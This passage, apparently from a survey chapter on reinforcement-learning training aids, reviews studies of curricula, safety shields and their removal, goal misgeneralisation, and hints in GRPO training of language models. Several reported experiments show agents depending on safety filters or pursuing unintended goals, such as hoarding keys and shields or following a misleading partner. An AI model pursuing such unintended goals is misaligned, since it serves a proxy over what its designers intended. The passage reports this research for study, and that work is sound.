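A drop in success after each change is normal. Resnick and colleagues describe effective training as a rising curve with a sudden fall whenever the start moves back. In the burning forest, progress stalled at each new map, and the stalls were longer when the agent had seen fewer maps beforehand. A stall much longer than the previous ones suggests that the step was too large, and the designer can return to the last stage and add one in between. Going back is not always necessary. In a few of Resnick and colleagues' runs, success fell to zero when the agent reached the start with no help and later recovered, though they could not tell why these runs recovered and others never did. If the designer saves a copy of the agent before each change, they can keep training to see whether it recovers and return to the copy if it doesn't.

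Agents can also forget what they learned with the aids. In one version of the Minecraft study, the program favoured requests on which the agent was improving. When the agent got better at collecting saplings, it received more requests for them, spent more time above ground, and improved at collecting other surface items, but it almost completely forgot how to obtain items from underground. It relearned them after another 1,000 to 2,000 updates, before the cycle repeated. Kanitscheider and colleagues stopped these cycles by favouring any request on which success was changing, whether up or down, so that a skill got more practice as soon as it began to fade.

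Withdrawal can cause forgetting in a similar way. An agent that has lost its shears and cannot yet make new ones never reaches the sheep, so it stops practising shearing. Its success rate from the old, aided start then falls, which the designer will see only by continuing to test from that start. Returning to old starts now and then also helps prevent forgetting. Florensa and colleagues took a third of their starts from earlier rounds, and PATH regularly returns to easy environments in its second phase, moving on immediately from any that the agent can still solve.

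A good average success rate can hide the fact that an agent still depends on an aid. If it succeeds in 90% of aided episodes and 10% of unaided ones, an equal mix of the two averages 50%. The ring task of Florensa and colleagues had a similar weakness, because the ring was already on the peg in 14% of the states available for testing. *DiscoDemo* (2026), a method for producing robot demonstrations, avoids this problem when it decides whether to move a start back. About half of its episodes begin at the hardest current point of a demonstration and the rest at easier ones, but only those from the hardest point count. The start moves back after nine successes in the last ten of these. This test is still easier to pass than it looks, because an agent with a true success rate of 70% has about a 15% chance of passing on any given set of ten episodes, and the program checks again after each new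 one.

A designer can also keep the help too long by waiting for a success rate that the agent cannot reach. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, which an agent can collect only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time, and a rule that removes the aid at 50% success will never take effect. They recommend watching whether the success rate is still changing instead of how high it is. But a steady rate can mean either that the agent has learned all it can or that it is stuck. The designer can directly measure how well the agent does without help by running a small share of episodes without it from the start of training and tracking their success rate separately.

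## Protecting agents during training, and what happens when the protection ends

Some aids keep an agent alive instead of bringing the goal closer. Armour, spare food, rescues from imminent accidents and filters that block dangerous actions make episodes last longer, which gives the agent more chances to reach a reward. They also remove the accidents from which it would learn to be careful.

Agents do not always learn the right lesson from accidents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots. Agents gained 1,000 points for reaching the goal, lost 1,000 for being caught and lost 1 for each step. The unprotected agents learned to wait in a corner the robots could not reach. They averaged −100, the penalty for doing nothing for 100 steps, when the best possible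 average was 991. An agent that had survived long enough to find the goal would have had a reason to leave the corner.

### Armour and filters

An agent that starts with armour on still loses some health when a zombie hits it, so it can learn that zombies are dangerous. The armour eventually wears out, but if the agent can observe its inventory, it can also learn to fight differently with and without armour.

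A safety filter checks every action throughout the episode and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones, which changes the dynamics (P) for the agent. For example, a step into lava becomes a step to the side. The guarantee that changing the start does not change the best action therefore does not apply. If the filter corrects every mistake without a penalty, walking towards the lava can be as good as walking around it. The agent usually cannot observe whether the filter is on. Rescue resets, which move the agent to a safe place just before an accident, have the same effect.

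Most studies that remove an agent's protection test filters and rescues, not supplied items. Their main lesson also applies to items, because an agent that has never suffered the consequences of a mistake has little reason to avoid it, whatever protected the agent. But the effect is probably smaller for items that run out or only reduce the harm. An item is most like a filter or rescue when it removes a danger completely for the whole episode, as a fire-resistance potion does with lava if it lasts long enough.

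*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that builds filters, called shields, for MiniGrid worlds with added dangers such as slippery tiles and moving adversaries. For each action in each state, the toolkit computes the risk that the agent will reach an unsafe state if it takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. The designer sets a limit on this risk, such as 1%. A pre-shield offers the agent only the actions within the limit, or the least risky ones if none qualify. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces any choice that is too risky.

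On a slippery path beside lava, shielded agents with limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer did not test the shielded agents without their shields, but the toolkit makes this easy because the shield is a separate layer around the environment.

### Whether agents come to depend on a filter

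Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested for dependence directly. "Run-time assurance" is their term for a safety filter. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft has to come within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 metres per second, and the filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. They compared five training configurations:

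| Configuration | Filter in training | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Its own actions and the ordinary reward |
| Baseline with punishment | No | The same, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit |
| Filter, no punishment | Yes | The actions it proposed, even if the filter replaced them |
| Filter with punishment | Yes | The same, with a penalty whenever the filter steps in |
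| Filter, corrected action | Yes | The actions the filter actually let through |

Hamilton and colleagues trained each configuration with 10 random seeds and tested the finished agents with the filter on and off. The results below are for PPO, a common learning algorithm. In these runs, the filter simulates a backup controller and gives it control if the agent's action would leave the backup unable to recover.

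| Task | Penalty for using the filter | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter, and that a penalty makes this less likely. In the docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 for each step on which the filter acted, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. It roughly halved the drop in the 2D task.

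They also report that dependence varied with the random seed, citing the wider spread of results without the filter. The spread in success rates is weak evidence for this, because any yes-or-no outcome with a 34% average has a standard deviation of 0.47, the figure they report, whether or not the agents differ. The spread in returns, which rose from 0.39 to 15.39, is better evidence, though it also includes differences between episodes.

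A success rate can miss unsafe behaviour. Unpenalised 2D agents trained with another filter, which uses a predefined set of safe states, docked in 85% of episodes with the filter and 83% without it. But without it they broke a safety limit about 155 times per episode, in episodes that averaged 230 steps, while penalised agents broke one about once per episode. The filter probably didn't cause the difference, because agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, and so with no reason to respect the limits, broke one about 132 times per episode. A test for dependence therefore needs to include agents that never had the protection, and to count violations as well as successes.

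PPO agents learned poorly from the corrected actions. On the pendulum task, they stayed within bounds for all 200 steps with the filter, which corrected their actions about 28 times per episode, but lasted 65 steps on average without it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the agent's value estimates on the action that was executed, since otherwise they credit outcomes to actions that never happened. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, however, PPO failed to improve in almost every case when it was trained on the filter's actions as if the agent had chosen them.

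Dependence was less common with SAC, the other algorithm tested. But in 2D docking with the predefined safe states, no SAC configuration succeeded in more than 6% of episodes, so success rates there could not fall much when the protection was removed.

### A penalty that did not teach enough caution

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues found a clearer drawback of filtered training in a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the filter estimates the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocks corridors that are too dangerous.

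In one experiment, a strict filter blocked actions with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and a permissive filter blocked those with more than a 50% risk. Agents received a reward of 100 for a win, -100 for a loss and -50 for a tie. Some agents also received -100 for every action the filter blocked, including actions they had not tried. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with the strict one.

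| Training | Wins without filter | Wins with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Strict filter, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict filter, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive filter, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

All the filtered agents earned more reward during training than the unfiltered one, but they won fewer games and crashed more often once the filter was removed. These gaps are too large to be due to chance in the games, though training with different random seeds might have changed them. The penalty helped, but with the strict filter it recovered less than half of the lost wins.

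Without a penalty, a blocked action never produces a bad outcome, so it can look like a safe alternative. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed because it applied to actions that could lead to a crash later, not to the action that immediately caused one. This may have made the danger harder for the agent to learn. The penalty was also the same whether the risk was just over the limit or close to certain, so the agent could not learn which blocked action was worse. The filter also kept the agent out of the most dangerous positions, so it had no practice at escaping them.

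### Removing the filter suddenly or gradually

Carr and colleagues let agents train with a filter for 1,000 episodes, then removed it while training continued. In one version they switched it off at once. In the other they gradually lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0, so that the agents increasingly faced the consequences of unsafe actions. The table gives the average number of safety violations across six gridworld tasks, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation per episode.

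| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

The violation count during learning makes gradual removal look better than it is, because the filter was still preventing some violations. The count after learning is a fairer comparison, and by that count gradual removal led to about one-hundredth as many violations as sudden removal.

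One of the tasks, a maze of traps, helps to explain why. An agent that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps without a filter, and takes about 47 steps to reach the goal with one. If the chance of a crash is the same on every step, a random agent has less than a 2% chance of surviving 47 steps without the filter. If the filter is off for a random 5% of steps, that chance rises to about 82%, so the agent can learn the penalty for hitting a trap and still reach the goal most of the time. A trained agent would crash less often, but the same logic applies.

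Even removing the filter suddenly led to fewer violations than training without one, the opposite of the Snake result. This is probably because these agents kept learning after the filter was removed, whereas the Snake agents played without the filter only in tests. Rewards were also so rare in Carr and colleagues' tasks that the unprotected agents sometimes learned very little.

If the filter has to learn what is dangerous, it may be better to introduce it late. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) trained a filter that predicts accidents using the agent's own model of the world. An untrained filter may block safe actions and prevent the exploration that would correct its mistakes. In a gridworld, the filter was therefore off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second one, and always on after episode 30. Agents trained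 on this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the filter on from the start.

### A teacher that chooses the rescues

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, called the teacher, that learns which rescues to give an agent and when to change them. The teacher does not need information about how to do the task. It has a fixed set of rescues and a rule that switches to the next one when the agent's return is high enough and its need for rescue is low enough. The teacher tries a rule on one agent, measures that agent's final performance, and adjusts the rule for the next agent.

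In the first test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid without falling into a lake. A soft reset put the agent back where it had been one step earlier, and a hard reset sent it back to the start. With hard resets alone, agents did not explore enough to reach the goal. With soft resets alone, they found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real task did not allow. After practising on 30 agents, the teacher settled on soft resets first and hard resets later. This sequence worked better than either type of reset alone or no rescues.

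In the second test, agents had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. The rescues kept the craft inside either a narrow or a wide funnel above the pad.

| Rescues in training | Failures during training | Success without rescues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Teacher's choice: narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

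Agents trained with the teacher's sequence performed nearly as well as agents trained without protection, with less than a hundredth of the failures. The sequence also worked for agents with noisy sensors or a smaller network, although the teacher had not been trained on either kind. A designer could therefore work out the sequence on cheap simulated agents and reuse it on expensive ones.

Turchetta and colleagues also limit how often an agent may need rescue, and prove that a tight enough limit makes the agent safe without help. An episode is the same with or without the protection until the first rescue, so after removal the agent can fail only in episodes where it would have needed rescue, or where the rescue would not have saved it. If it needs 0.05 rescues per episode on average and never fails while protected, it will fail in at most 5% of episodes without protection. This fits Hamilton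 and colleagues' pendulum results for PPO, where agents from three configurations (the baseline and the two filtered ones without corrected actions) never triggered the filter in the final tests and did equally well without it. However, this bound on failures is often loose. Their penalised 2D docking agents triggered the filter with predefined safe states about once per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing, yet they docked in 89% of episodes without the filter.

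### Recent tests of removal

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues studied action masks, which work like pre-shields, in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). Their masks hide unsafe actions, such as walking into lava, and impossible ones, such as opening a door when none is nearby. They tested agents in MiniHack and Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The performance of ordinary agents trained with masks collapsed without them, because the agents had never needed to learn when each action was suitable.

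Training without masks causes a different problem. Descending works only on a staircase, so an agent that has not yet found one learns from repeated failures that descending is useless. Because its neural network shares parameters between situations, the action also becomes less likely on the staircase itself. Zabounidis and colleagues prove, for a simplified network with n actions, that its probability there is at most

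e⁻ᴷ/n,

where K grows with each training update before the agent reaches a staircase. With 20 actions and K = 5, the probability falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3,000.

Their remedy is to keep the masks during training, teach the network to predict them, and use the predictions in place of the masks at test time. Agents scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with the true ones. The agent still needs a filter, but the filter can now work from the agent's own observations instead of requiring perfect information.

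In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a safety filter, then removed the filter. The filter tracks a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and changes the robot's action as little as possible to stop the margin shrinking too fast. With a limit of 10% per step, a robot 1 metre from a wall could move at most 10 centimetres closer on the next step and 9 on the one after. During training, the robot also received a safety reward that depended on its position and the action it proposed. It later climbed real stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. The safety reward is more informative than a flat penalty for every blocked action, which may help to explain why the robot learned more caution than the Snake agents.

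### Keep the protection, penalise its use or fade it

If the same filter will be available in deployment, keeping it on is the safest choice. In Snake, every agent won between 906 and 925 games with the filter on, regardless of how it had trained. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and deploying with the same filter need not reduce the performance an agent can reach. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter stays on in deployment and the task reward contains no safety term, so the agent does not have to trade safety against reward.

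The filter should normally be on during training too. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots for a competitive game, calls using the same filter during and after training "critical", because the agent learns to avoid actions that the filter would override. Könighofer and colleagues tested a simpler Snake agent with a filter on. It won 96 of 100 games if it had also trained with the filter, and 54 if it had not.

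Sometimes the protection can't be kept after training. Turchetta and colleagues cite motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions only inside a laboratory, and Yang and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy sensors. If accidents in training would be expensive, the designer can keep the filter on and penalise the agent when it intervenes, preferably by an amount that reflects the danger. In a simulator, where accidents do no damage, a filter may be unnecessary. Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results by training without one and penalising violations directly.

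Fading is most useful when an unprotected agent would almost never reach a reward. It requires some accidents, so it suits simulators better than physical robots. If even a few accidents are unacceptable, the designer can instead move to stricter rescues, as the teacher did, and remove them only when the agent hardly ever needs them.

If the protection is a starting item such as armour, the designer can keep it by making sure the agent always has armour when people use the agent. The designer can fade it by supplying armour in a shrinking share of episodes, or by supplying weaker armour over time. Penalising its use is harder, because armour works without any decision by the agent, but the designer could subtract reward for the damage that each blow would have done without armour. Even then, an agent that has learned caution may keep collecting armour it no longer needs.

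## Checking what the agent has come to pursue

An agent that cannot fight without armour lacks a skill, like the docking agents that failed without their safety filter. If an agent fights well but keeps collecting armour after the last zombie is dead, researchers call the problem goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in new conditions, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

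*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail either by losing its skills or by using them to pursue the wrong goal. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order and dropped out at random during the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and carry on alone. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, its skills failed and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the bot for one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles. It collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could observe its past rewards.

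The bot was a training aid, and the agent could carry on after it left, so the agent would have passed a test that only removed the aid. To find out what an agent pursues, the designer also has to leave the aid in place and make it useless or harmful.

"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour and implies nothing about its desires. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested for goal-directed behaviour on a 20 × 20 grid in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They calculated whether a path looked more like that of an agent heading for some square or the product of fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. The probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for the paths of an agent that had lost its way. The calculation soon becomes unworkable in larger worlds, so in practice researchers infer the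 goal from well-chosen tests.

### Why constant conditions leave the goal open

Training rewards a policy only for what it does in the situations that occur during training. If tools are always scarce, an agent that collects every tool it sees gets about as much reward as one that stops when it has enough. Likewise, if danger is always present, an agent that always seeks protection gets about as much as one that seeks it only when threatened. This problem can arise even when the reward is entirely correct, unlike the bonuses that probably caused some of the gridworld hunters to stall. Changing the agent's starting conditions doesn't change the best action in any state, but the agent may never visit the states where the two policies differ.

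A few exceptions in training may not be enough to stop an agent from learning an unintended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call each layout of the world a level, and study levels that reveal the difference between the intended goal and an unintended one. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is revealing, a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses at most α in average return. When 1% of levels are revealing, this policy comes within 0.01 of the best possible average, and training that stops at that accuracy may settle on it.

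This proves only that the error is possible. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended goal when it is simpler than the intended one or offers more frequent feedback. Pursuing aids often fits that description, because an agent reaches nearby food long before it completes a hunt.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld to show how an agent's own success can take it into unfamiliar conditions. It is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent sees the whole grid and how many shields it holds, up to 10. It gains 1 point for each apple. The monsters chase it, sometimes moving twice in a turn, and the agent loses 1 point for each collision. If it holds a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters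 remain and on apples afterwards.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. They used 10 random seeds for each length and trained every agent for at least 3 billion steps. They then dropped the best and worst agent for each length and tested the other eight in 100 episodes of 200 steps.

In these tests, the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes, and kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

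The short episodes caused the error because monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. An agent does well in such an episode whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only while there are monsters. Longer episodes include the period after the agent has destroyed the monsters, when chasing shields means eating fewer apples. The agents trained on short episodes ended up between the two policies, since they still ate some apples after the monsters were gone. They may have been cautious because they had hardly ever seen a grid without monsters, but they missed the same number of apples whatever the reason.

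All three groups had the same starting conditions, rules and reward, so a designer checking only the start states would have found nothing wrong. This matters for aided starts because designers often shorten episodes when they make the start easier, as Tao and colleagues did for starts near the goal. In a shortened episode, an agent that starts with a sword and a nearby zombie may never experience the time after the fight.

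### Hoarding keys

Langosco and colleagues found a similar error with a prerequisite item. In their Keys and Chests mazes, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

In the test mazes, the agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The delay reduced their discounted return. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to collect keys partly because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests.

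### How much variety corrects the error

In the game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end in training. When they then moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and raising that share helped further.

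Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 training runs and added a control in which the coin was invisible. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level scored nearly the same in the altered levels whether or not the coin was visible, so they had mostly been hitting it by accident. When the training coins were placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, agents learned to find coins throughout it, so training did not have to cover every test position.

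A maze task needed more variation in training than CoinRun did. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agents still used the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, so a designer can't take the 2% from CoinRun as a general rule.

Inspecting an agent's internals is also an unreliable way to identify its goal. The CoinRun agents included a second network, called the critic, that estimated how promising each situation was. It gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it ran straight on all 114 times it reached the wall. So a high estimate for situations with an aid would be weak evidence that the agent seeks the aid.

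### Training on the levels with the most regret

Designers can add revealing levels by hand only if they think of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way of finding such levels automatically. A program called the adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return, and the agent trains on those levels. If the agent hoards keys, it has high regret in levels with many keys and few chests, so it trains on them more. The aim is to minimise the largest regret the adversary can produce, an objective called minimax regret.

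In theory, if the agent's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. The simplest version of this guarantee assumes the agent can observe everything relevant about the level.

The experiments compared two regret-based methods with random sampling. Prioritised level replay stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret, looks for replacements among new random levels, and trains only on those it has stored. ACCEL, which Liu and Chen compared with PATH, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could vary a revealing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

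| Task | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share of revealing levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were revealing. ACCEL with exact calculations of regret worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. In the dish task with very few revealing levels, random sampling achieved less in 1.5 billion training steps than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

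The dish task also suggests that conspicuous aids are riskier. The agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the input encoded each position only once, even random sampling was fairly robust with few revealing levels.

The regret-based methods failed when the adversary could not reach a revealing level. When the training distribution contained no revealing levels, ACCEL succeeded only in a version that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. By the same logic, a level generator for aided training must be able to change the amount of each aid.

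They also failed when the estimate of regret was poor. Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute for small mazes. A practical alternative is to use the highest return achieved so far on the level. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, though its true regret is about 2. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

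This weakness matters for aids because designers mainly use them when rewards are sparse. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that regret estimates become noisy under sparse rewards, and considers choosing levels by the agent's success rate instead. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a regret estimate that identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates.

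Even an exact calculation gives little weight to mistakes that barely reduce the return. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a detour that delays three chests by 40 steps lowers a return of nearly 3 by about 0.12. Some trained agents still missed the cheese in certain places. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, which designers may not have checked.

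### Whether the goal outlasts the aid

An agent may keep a goal that formed around an aid after the aid is withdrawn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, then trained most of them to reach another. They tested 108 agents on every pairing of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Agents still preferred the colour or shape of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object shared neither.

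These agents had earned reward for reaching the first object, whereas reaching an aid normally earns no reward. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, and used only mazes. Still, their results are a reason to test for unintended goals both before and after withdrawing the aid.

### What this predicts about aids

These experiments varied how scarce the keys were, how long danger lasted in training, and where the coin or cheese lay, but none varied the items supplied to the agent. They support a prediction that agents can form unintended goals around aids, though they do not measure how often this happens. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the error, so the frequency is unknown even for other features of the environment.

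The risk probably differs between aids. An agent that always starts with shears has little chance to learn to hoard them, because it never practises collecting them, whereas an agent that finds shears on the ground in every episode gets that practice. Food that regrows nearby may be riskier still, because the agent can return to it indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a related case, in which the reward function mistakenly includes a reward for a means to the goal. If the agent can repeat the means at every step but reach the goal only rarely, even a small reward for the means can make it optimal never to pursue the goal.

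### A test with useless aids

An experiment could settle the question by varying the amount of each aid separately in training. If shears and sheep always became scarcer together in the wool task, nobody could tell which change had caused a difference. Groups of agents could instead train with no shears, one pair or many pairs on the ground, with sheep either near or far in each case. Another group could train with amounts that change from episode to episode.

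In the test, each agent would already hold a pair of shears and need one block of wool. Spare shears would lie in the opposite direction from a visible sheep, so collecting them would only waste time. The experimenters would count how often the agent went for the shears first. They would repeat the test with the shears invisible, like the coin in CoinRun, to count accidental pick-ups. They would also repeat it with another useless object in place of the shears, to identify agents that collect everything. A separate test would remove all the shears but leave the materials to make them.

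| Without supplied shears | With useless spare shears | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Makes shears and gets wool | Goes to the sheep | Neither |
| Fails | Goes to the sheep | Dependence |
| Makes shears and gets wool | Collects the spares first | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Fails | Collects the spares first | Both |

An agent might also collect the spare shears out of habit. Psychologists distinguish habits from goals by making a reward worthless after training. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes rats that learn to press a lever for food and then eat until they are full. After moderate training they press less, but after extensive training they often keep pressing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines a version of this test for AI agents. For the wool task, experimenters could put the spare shears behind an unfamiliar obstacle.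 An agent that works out a new route to them is pursuing the shears, while one that takes them only in familiar layouts may be repeating a learned response.

The experimenters should run these tests before withdrawing the aid, just after, and again after more training without it. They should also report every training run. Dropping the best and worst runs, as in Monster Gridworld, gives a steadier average but could hide a single agent that hoards.

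## Hints and partial solutions in the training of language models

When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, it typically writes an answer to a problem, and a program gives it 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. A hint in the prompt, or the first few lines of a solution, therefore changes the start state (ρ), much as a pickaxe in the inventory does for a game agent. It moves the model closer to the reward without changing the reward itself.

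The model's input also shows whether there is a hint, just as a Minecraft agent's observations show whether it holds a sword. The model may therefore learn to solve problems with hints and still fail without them.

### Learning from a group of answers

Hints are especially useful in group-relative training, a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The best-known version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares them. An answer with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

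Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A group of G answers then contains both right and wrong ones with probability

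1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate per answer | Share of groups that are informative |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% makes about 13 times as many groups informative. A hint that raises it to 99% doesn't increase the number of informative groups, because nearly every attempt then succeeds.

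Larger groups are an alternative. With 64 answers, 47% of groups are informative at a 1% success rate, but each group takes eight times as much computation. If the success rate is one in 100,000, all 64 answers will almost always be wrong. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried other remedies on mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row. Rewarding more varied output made the text increasingly random without making many more problems solvable. Mixing in easy problems sped up progress at first, but training mostly improved what the model could already do, and it ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone.

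### Hints that the model writes for itself

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained writes its own hints. It sees the reference solution while writing them, but not while attempting the problem. The hints come in three levels, none of which should reveal the final answer.

In one problem, the model must find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The weakest hint is to rewrite both numerals in terms of b. The middle one is to combine the two expressions so that b cancels. The strongest gives the expressions, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the subtraction that removes b. The model still has to work out that b + 7 must divide 56, find the bases 21 and 49, and add them to get 70.

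The model first answers each problem several times without a hint. If every answer is wrong, it tries again with the weakest hint, then the next weakest, until at least one answer is right or there are no hints left. The model therefore gets fewer hints as it improves, and the number of problems that needed hints did fall during training.

To test the hints, Liao and colleagues used about 4,500 problems for which ordinary training had never produced a correct answer. The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows its average score without hints on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 training steps.

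| Source of the training hints | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, a much stronger model | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| The student, once before training | 55.6 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| The student, throughout training | 56.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 |

The model scored 53.3 before training and 54.1 after training without hints, so every kind of hint helped. Fresh hints had little advantage over fixed ones at this stage. But at level 2 with 400 steps, the student scored 58.3 with fresh hints and 55.4 with fixed ones. This gap would be expected if fixed hints gradually stop matching the student's mistakes. Variety explains only part of the gap, because rotating among ten fixed hints raised the fixed-hint score by just 0.9.

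The model without hints scored 54.1 and the best single-level variant scored 58.3, but their training runs differed in length. Longer training would probably not have helped the model without hints, because its performance got worse as training went on. Choosing the hint level by the student's failures raised the score further, to 59.2.

These problems were unusually hard. On 15,000 problems of mixed difficulty, self-hinting beat ordinary GRPO by only 1.2 to 2.0 points for three models. Training one of these models took 2.3 times as long with self-hinting as with GRPO, but only 1.2 times as long with a simpler version that chose the hint level from the previous pass through the data.

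In another variant, the model wrote its answers with the hint, but the algorithm updated it as if it had written them without the hint. This variant scored 56.5 instead of 59.2. The agents that learned from a safety filter's corrected actions had a similar problem.

### Starting partway through a solution

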